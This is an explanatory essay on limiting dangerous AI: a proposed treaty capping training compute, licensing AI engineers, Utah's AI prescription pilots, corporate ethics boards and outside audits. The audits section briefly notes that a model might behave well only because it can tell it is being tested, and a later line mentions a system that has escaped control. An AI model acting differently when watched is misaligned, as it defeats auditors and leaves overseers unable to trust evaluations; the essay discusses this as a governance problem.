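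### A treaty against premature superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that goes much further. They published it in November 2025, before the incidents that made many people take the danger seriously. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

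The main limit is on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

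Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Governments would trace existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would take about two to four years to reach the banned level, depending on the precision of their calculations. But they could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP within one or two weeks, so inspectors couldn't enforce that part of the treaty by looking only for large groups of chips.

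The faster training methods improve, the sooner counting chips would stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need less than 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

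The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more powerful general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike this but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. These methods might work for well-known researchers at large companies, but a small group working secretly for a government would be much harder to find, especially if AI systems were doing most of the research.

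Countries that broke the treaty would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, other members could take stronger action to disrupt the project. This threat might be needed to make the treaty credible, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war.

Critics may fear that this monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it but think an uncontrolled race is worse, because one to ten people could end up in charge of the first superintelligence. That comparison assumes somebody will build superintelligence fairly soon and be able to control it. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology would see no benefit in the monitoring, only a large new surveillance system meant to prevent something that wouldn't have happened anyway.

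Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because developers can't predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, they say, limits on training are no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people use it. They say the same of AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, so a treaty designed in 2025 might now need to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

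The length of the pause is another obstacle. For people who expect superintelligence to cure ageing, a delay of decades could mean far more deaths than the few years in most of Bostrom's examples. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a good deal but might also be too short. They prefer a treaty that can last for decades, since governments could end it early.

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with openness and measures that build trust, because neither the United States nor China is ready to sign an agreement. The new dialogue and warning channel look like that first stage. Lifland wants to move much faster. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without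 falling behind. Amodei rejects such a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### Two ways to read the record

| Response | Kind | What it cost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Voluntary | Two weeks of some training | Mostly OpenAI |
| Halting GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | Sales of a finished model | Anyone |
| White House accord | Unenforceable promise | Little so far | Outside auditors |
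| Anthropic's training delay | Voluntary | At least six weeks on one model | Anthropic and any evaluators it informs |
| US–China warning channel | Agreement between governments | Very little | Each government |
| US limits on chip exports | Binding | Sales to China | US officials |

The timing of these responses gives some reason for hope. The 2023 letter failed when AI had done little visible harm, and Anthropic was still weakening its promises in February 2026. After July, the companies paused training, withheld a model and let in outside evaluators, and two rival governments agreed to warn each other about accidents. People seem to act once they can see the danger, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis. Anthropic's latest delay came without a new incident, so at least one company may have learned to act earlier.

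A sceptical reader will notice that companies and governments gave up little. The pauses lasted weeks, the companies decided when to end them, and Google kept releasing models while Anthropic waited. The only binding measure in the table is itself part of the race. On this view, companies and governments take precautions only until the precautions threaten their position.

The small steps taken so far could be the beginning of serious restraint or the most that rivals will ever accept. Another incident followed by another short pause wouldn't show which. Much better evidence would be a government forcing its own leading companies to accept a limit that hurt them while a foreign rival was still close behind. Examples include a law imposing Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, or an American-Chinese agreement to limit training and allow inspections.

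Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of such a law or agreement by the end of 2027 if the hopeful reading is right, and a 10% chance if the sceptical one is. Someone who now finds the two readings equally likely should become about 83% confident in the hopeful one if the law or agreement happens, and about 36% confident if it doesn't. Failure would be weaker evidence than success because treaties and laws take time even if the hopeful reading is right. The long wait for a clear answer is a problem if AI is improving as fast as Amodei and Lifland think.

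## Professional licences and ethics boards as limits on AI

Besides treaties and new AI laws, professional licences and ethics boards could limit dangerous AI work. Careless surgeons and bridge engineers can kill people, and most patients and drivers can't judge their work beforehand, so governments require them to be licensed. Some people want AI engineers to be licensed too. Others hope ethics boards could stop a company before it builds or releases something terrible.

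### How a licence restrains people

To get a licence, people usually have to earn a degree, practise under supervision and pass an exam. They then owe a duty to the public as well as to whoever pays them, so an engineer can't approve an unsafe bridge just because the city wants a cheap one. If they break the rules, a professional board can fine them, suspend them or end their career.

The threat of losing a licence also helps people refuse bad orders. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them badly, because the doctor would be committing malpractice. A programmer without a licence can refuse a similar order, but her manager can ask somebody else.

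Suppose a company needs one engineer to approve a dangerous system and has 20 it could ask. If each decides independently and has an 80% chance of refusing, all 20 will refuse only about 1% of the time. If a clear rule and the fear of losing a licence raised each engineer's chance of refusing to 99%, all 20 would refuse about 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a rule that binds every engineer can prevent such approvals much more reliably than the good character of most engineers.

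Licensing can also settle who is to blame. In 1981 a walkway collapse at a Kansas City hotel killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, but argued that another engineer was responsible for that part. The disciplinary committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers ruled that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. AI companies have no such rule, although hundreds of people may work on one model.

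### A Hippocratic oath for AI engineers

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma wants to make AI engineering a profession like medicine. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that governments lack the expertise to regulate the details of AI and that people harmed by it rarely win in court. As an example of careless engineering, she cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out for COVID-19. Researchers who examined 62 of the models found none fit for use on patients, but hospitals had already begun using such tools.

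Her plan has five main steps.

1. Universities make safety, security and ethics compulsory in AI degrees. Very few do so now.
2. Congress creates a national licensing board that includes members of the public as well as engineers.
3. The board decides what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but collecting the training data or testing the model might not.
4. The board and professional associations write detailed technical and ethical standards, and update them as the field learns more.
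5. Disciplinary tribunals investigate complaints and can take away an engineer's licence. People harmed by bad engineering can also sue for malpractice.

Sharma's *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, explains why engineers might welcome professional licensing. They could cite professional standards when a manager wanted to skip safety checks, and their employers would probably pay for their malpractice insurance. Courts would also judge them by what competent engineers normally do, so an engineer who had followed good practice would not lose a case merely because the system failed.

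In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of an early version of the proposal, but wrote that licensing software engineers had never seemed feasible to him and that he wasn't sure it was feasible now. He gave no reasons in his short post, but one plausible objection is that a licensing exam can test only what a profession already knows, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

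Sharma answers a similar objection by arguing that no profession has complete standards. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly why they work, and a minimum standard can still rule out the worst practices. This is a good answer for familiar mistakes, such as training a medical tool on the wrong patients, but it is much less convincing for superintelligence, where meeting a minimum standard might not change the outcome.

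Standards also take a long time to write. Sharma's template is the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to write. Six years before the end of 2026, GPT-3 was the leading language model. Engineers could agree on simpler rules much faster, but they would have to keep rewriting them.

### Professions that protect themselves

Critics say that professions use licensing to keep out competitors and raise their prices, and Sharma accepts that this happens. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed professions, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She also admits that medical boards often fail to discipline bad doctors because the boards have too little money and staff.

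Her answer is to design the AI board differently. She suggests that practising engineers should not have a majority on it, that its disciplinary work should be open to the public, and that a separate body such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does in accounting. Competition authorities could also take the board to court if it kept people out without good reason.

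These measures would help with ordinary protectionism, but AI has a further problem. A handful of companies employ many of the people who understand the strongest models. Experts chosen from those companies might write standards that suit their employers, but without them the board might not know enough about the systems it regulates.

### Do licences and codes change what people do?

The evidence that licensing improves quality is weak. A 2015 White House report reviewed 12 studies, and only two found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with stricter rules for dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dental care cost more in those states.

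The evidence on midwifery is more hopeful. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American licensing laws from the first four decades of the 20th century and estimated that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

The two findings are compatible because many early midwives had no formal training, so a licence could make a real difference, whereas stricter rules for dentists only raised the requirements for people who were already qualified. Engineers at frontier AI developers look more like the dentists, since these companies hire some of the best in the world. An entry exam would probably do little to make their work safer. If licensing helped, it would be because licensed engineers would have a duty to the public and could be punished for breaching it.

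A code of ethics without punishment may do very little. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, has had such a code since 1972. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested its effect on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just become a lead developer at a company and decided what to do in 11 situations based on real dilemmas. About half learned that the company was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

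The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. One was modelled on the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group also got a general reminder about ethics, so the experiment tested only whether the code adds anything to that. Participants answered a questionnaire about an imaginary company, so the experiment didn't show how people act when their jobs are at risk.

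Real examples may teach engineers more than principles do. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing to. The scandal may have taught them something, or students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. If the story made the difference, engineers might learn more from the attack on Hugging Face than from a list of principles.

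McNamara and colleagues also mention several studies in other fields that found people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and others that found no effect. Enforcement may explain some of the difference. *Good apples in good barrels* reports that strongly enforced codes appear to reduce unethical behaviour, though only a limited number of studies support this. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) notes that codes such as the ACM's are often too vague to tell developers what to do, which makes it easier for companies to talk about ethics without changing anything.

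Sharma proposes detailed standards and tribunals to enforce them, which would deal with both weaknesses. But no country has tried this on AI engineers, so the best evidence we have comes from other professions.

### Utah's doctors against an AI prescriber

Existing professions can also limit AI in their own fields. In most places only licensed people may prescribe drugs, so an AI system may not, however capable it is. Utah tested how strong this protection is.

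In January 2026 Utah made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one or handle controlled drugs. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) explains that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax the rules for companies using AI. The office did so for Doctronic.

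The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of its members (eight doctors and three physician assistants) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because patients who keep renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

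The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch. The response invited the board to help examine the results, but reminded members that the board's role was only advisory. If the system proved safe, doctors would later review renewals after the AI had issued them, and eventually they would review only a random sample.

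Safety evidence was limited at that point. News From The States reported that the state knew of no serious safety incidents, but that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. Because a doctor approved every renewal, the lack of known incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform on its own.

Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the dispute as doctors resisting cheaper care. It cites a study in which Doctronic's treatment plan matched a clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Doctors have an interest in keeping this work for themselves, but the board's complaint that nobody had consulted it was fair regardless, and other doctors shared its concerns. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members,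 urged the board to push for strong safeguards.

The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In October Utah went further and let an AI system from another company, Nolla Health, write new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that Utah has also brought in outside evaluators.

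| Nolla patients | What a doctor checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Prescriptions once a week, after they have gone out |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

This resembles the imaginary benefits ministry described earlier, where people checked fewer decisions as the AI proved reliable. It may well be sensible for acne creams. The most likely side effects are redness and dry skin, and the app costs about $5 a month plus the medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. The danger is that the same steps will seem as sensible for stronger drugs.

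Utah's doctors failed to keep AI out of their field because their power to do so came from laws that the state could choose not to enforce. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the state's licensing division agreed not to apply parts of the medical, pharmacy and telehealth rules to the companies in the new pilots. In 2025, Illinois took the opposite approach and banned AI systems from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. A profession can therefore keep AI out of its field for as long as lawmakers support it, but lawmakers have a reason to withdraw that support if AI makes care cheaper.

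### Three boards under pressure

Ethics boards have even less secure powers, because the company they are supposed to restrain usually creates them, appoints their members and can close them down. Most can only advise, though a few can block a product or dismiss the head of the company.

Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. The council planned to meet four times that year but had no power to stop a project. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest against her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met. The council could not restrain Google, because the company could choose its members and end it without asking anyone.

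Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings.

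Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board had some influence, but mostly through the embarrassment its members could cause by resigning, which they could do only once. Its earlier success didn't last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

OpenAI's board of directors had far more power than either of these groups. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the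 board.

This episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people sometimes think, because a law firm's review found that the directors acted out of lost trust in Altman, not concern about product safety. They also explained themselves very poorly, and might have kept more support if they had given clear reasons. But if a board tried to stop a dangerous model, the staff and the main investor could still threaten to take the work elsewhere, so the right to dismiss the chief executive may not be enough.

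### How to design a better board

In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier draw on such failures and set out five choices a company has to make.

- What the board is responsible for, such as advising directors or overseeing the release of models.
- Its legal structure, including whether it belongs to the company or is a separate organisation.
- Who sits on it, and how members join and leave.
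- How it makes decisions, and whether the company has to follow them.
- What resources it needs, including money, staff and information.

The three cases show how much these choices depend on one another. Axon's board had qualified members and a clear voting procedure, but the company could ignore the result. OpenAI's directors could make a binding decision but couldn't keep the staff. Even a board with every legal power would need good information, because it can't block a dangerous model it doesn't know about.

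Companies have a reason to avoid making an ethics board's decisions binding, since the board might block a valuable product by mistake. One compromise would let the board delay a release for 60 days and publish its reasons, with a longer delay if an outside regulator agreed. The company could eventually overrule a bad decision, but the public would be able to read the board's objections.

### The boards that frontier developers have now

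| Company | Body | Members | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Directors of OpenAI's non-profit foundation | Can stop the release of a model |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outsiders with no financial stake in the company | Can choose a majority of the company's directors |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council and AGI Safety Council | Senior staff | Review projects and advise on risks |

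OpenAI's committee has the most direct power, and at least one member, Paul Christiano, takes the risk of extinction very seriously. The foundation also appoints the company's directors. But a veto that cost the company billions might turn staff and investors against the committee, which is the same problem the directors faced in 2023.

Anthropic's trust is further from everyday decisions. It can't veto a model, but it can choose directors who would. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but the provision also gives investors a way to override the trust. Anthropic's shares began trading only recently, so it is still unclear how the trust will cope with public shareholders.

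Google DeepMind's councils are the least independent of the three because their members work there, but for the same reason they probably know the most about the models they review. Meta's Oversight Board is made up of outsiders and its decisions on individual posts are binding, but it deals with social media, not the danger of AI models. Under the White House accord, Meta and the other signatories have also promised a board committee.

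### Outside audits

Unlike an ethics board, which judges what a company should do, an auditor checks what the company has done. State laws have begun to bring outside auditors into AI. California has chosen to set up a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois has chosen to require developers to have an audit.

A registry makes it easier to see who the auditors are and to notice those with a bad record, but it doesn't by itself make a company hire one. A duty to hire an auditor ensures that somebody looks, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor will be tempted to pick a lenient one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved Enron's accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. The United States then set up a body to inspect the auditors of public companies.

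AI auditors also have less evidence to work with than accountants do. They can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept its models secure, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a model that passed those tests is safe. If the model behaved well only because it could tell that people were testing it, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed every rule, and the model might still be unsafe.

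Auditors need access and the freedom to report their findings as much as they need independence. METR had that freedom only partly at Anthropic. Letting auditors report confidentially to a regulator would avoid some of these limits on reporting, because the company would have less reason to worry about rivals reading the report.

### Which dangers they can reach

Licences and ethics boards mostly regulate products and services, so they could miss dangers that arise before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Sharma exempts research laboratories from her licence because their engineers are not building systems for the public, just as a doctor studying a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. This exemption covers some of the work that poses the greatest catastrophic risk, including attempts to build AI that improves itself.

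Legislators could fairly easily write a licensing law that covers anyone who trains or runs a model above a certain level of capability, whether or not it is for sale. A California law passed in 2025 already requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These summaries give officials some information, but not the power to approve or forbid the work.

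Models that people can download freely are harder to control, because taking away an engineer's licence for releasing one wouldn't delete the copies. Sharma suggests that the profession could forbid its members to release very capable models for free download, so that a company such as Meta could not order its engineers to do it. But she leaves open-source communities outside the licence, so their members could still release models that licensed engineers were not allowed to.

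A country can also enforce licensing only within its borders. It can refuse to let foreign companies sell AI products there without a licensed engineer's approval, and if its market is large, they would have a strong reason to comply. That protects customers from bad products, but it doesn't stop a foreign government or laboratory from building a dangerous system for its own use. He Jiankui edited embryos although almost all of his profession opposed it, and his work required patients and a clinic, which building an AI system does not.

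The last difficulty is that AI systems now do much of the engineering. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and no board can threaten to end its career. A partial answer is to apply the rule from the Kansas City hotel and hold the human who approves the work responsible for all of it. This would give her a strong reason to be careful, but an engineer who signs for the work of 1,000 AI agents can't read it all. She has to either trust other AI systems to check it or refuse to sign.

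In Utah, every prescription from Nolla carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. If a doctor checks only one prescription in ten, patients can blame the clinician named on the other nine, even though that clinician didn't decide to prescribe them.

Licences, boards and audits are best suited to harms that happen often, that people can trace to a particular decision, and that leave time to correct the rules. Examples include wrong prescriptions, unfair hiring software and careless use of face recognition. A board that can veto releases could also stop a company from selling a model that helps criminals make weapons, if tests reveal the danger and nobody steals or copies the model first. None of these measures could do much against a system that had already escaped control.

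Professions may do more to slow the gradual handover of control to AI, because they can insist that qualified people keep doing some of the work. Utah could, for example, require doctors to handle a tenth of prescription renewals without AI, but the medical board would need more than an advisory role to insist on it.
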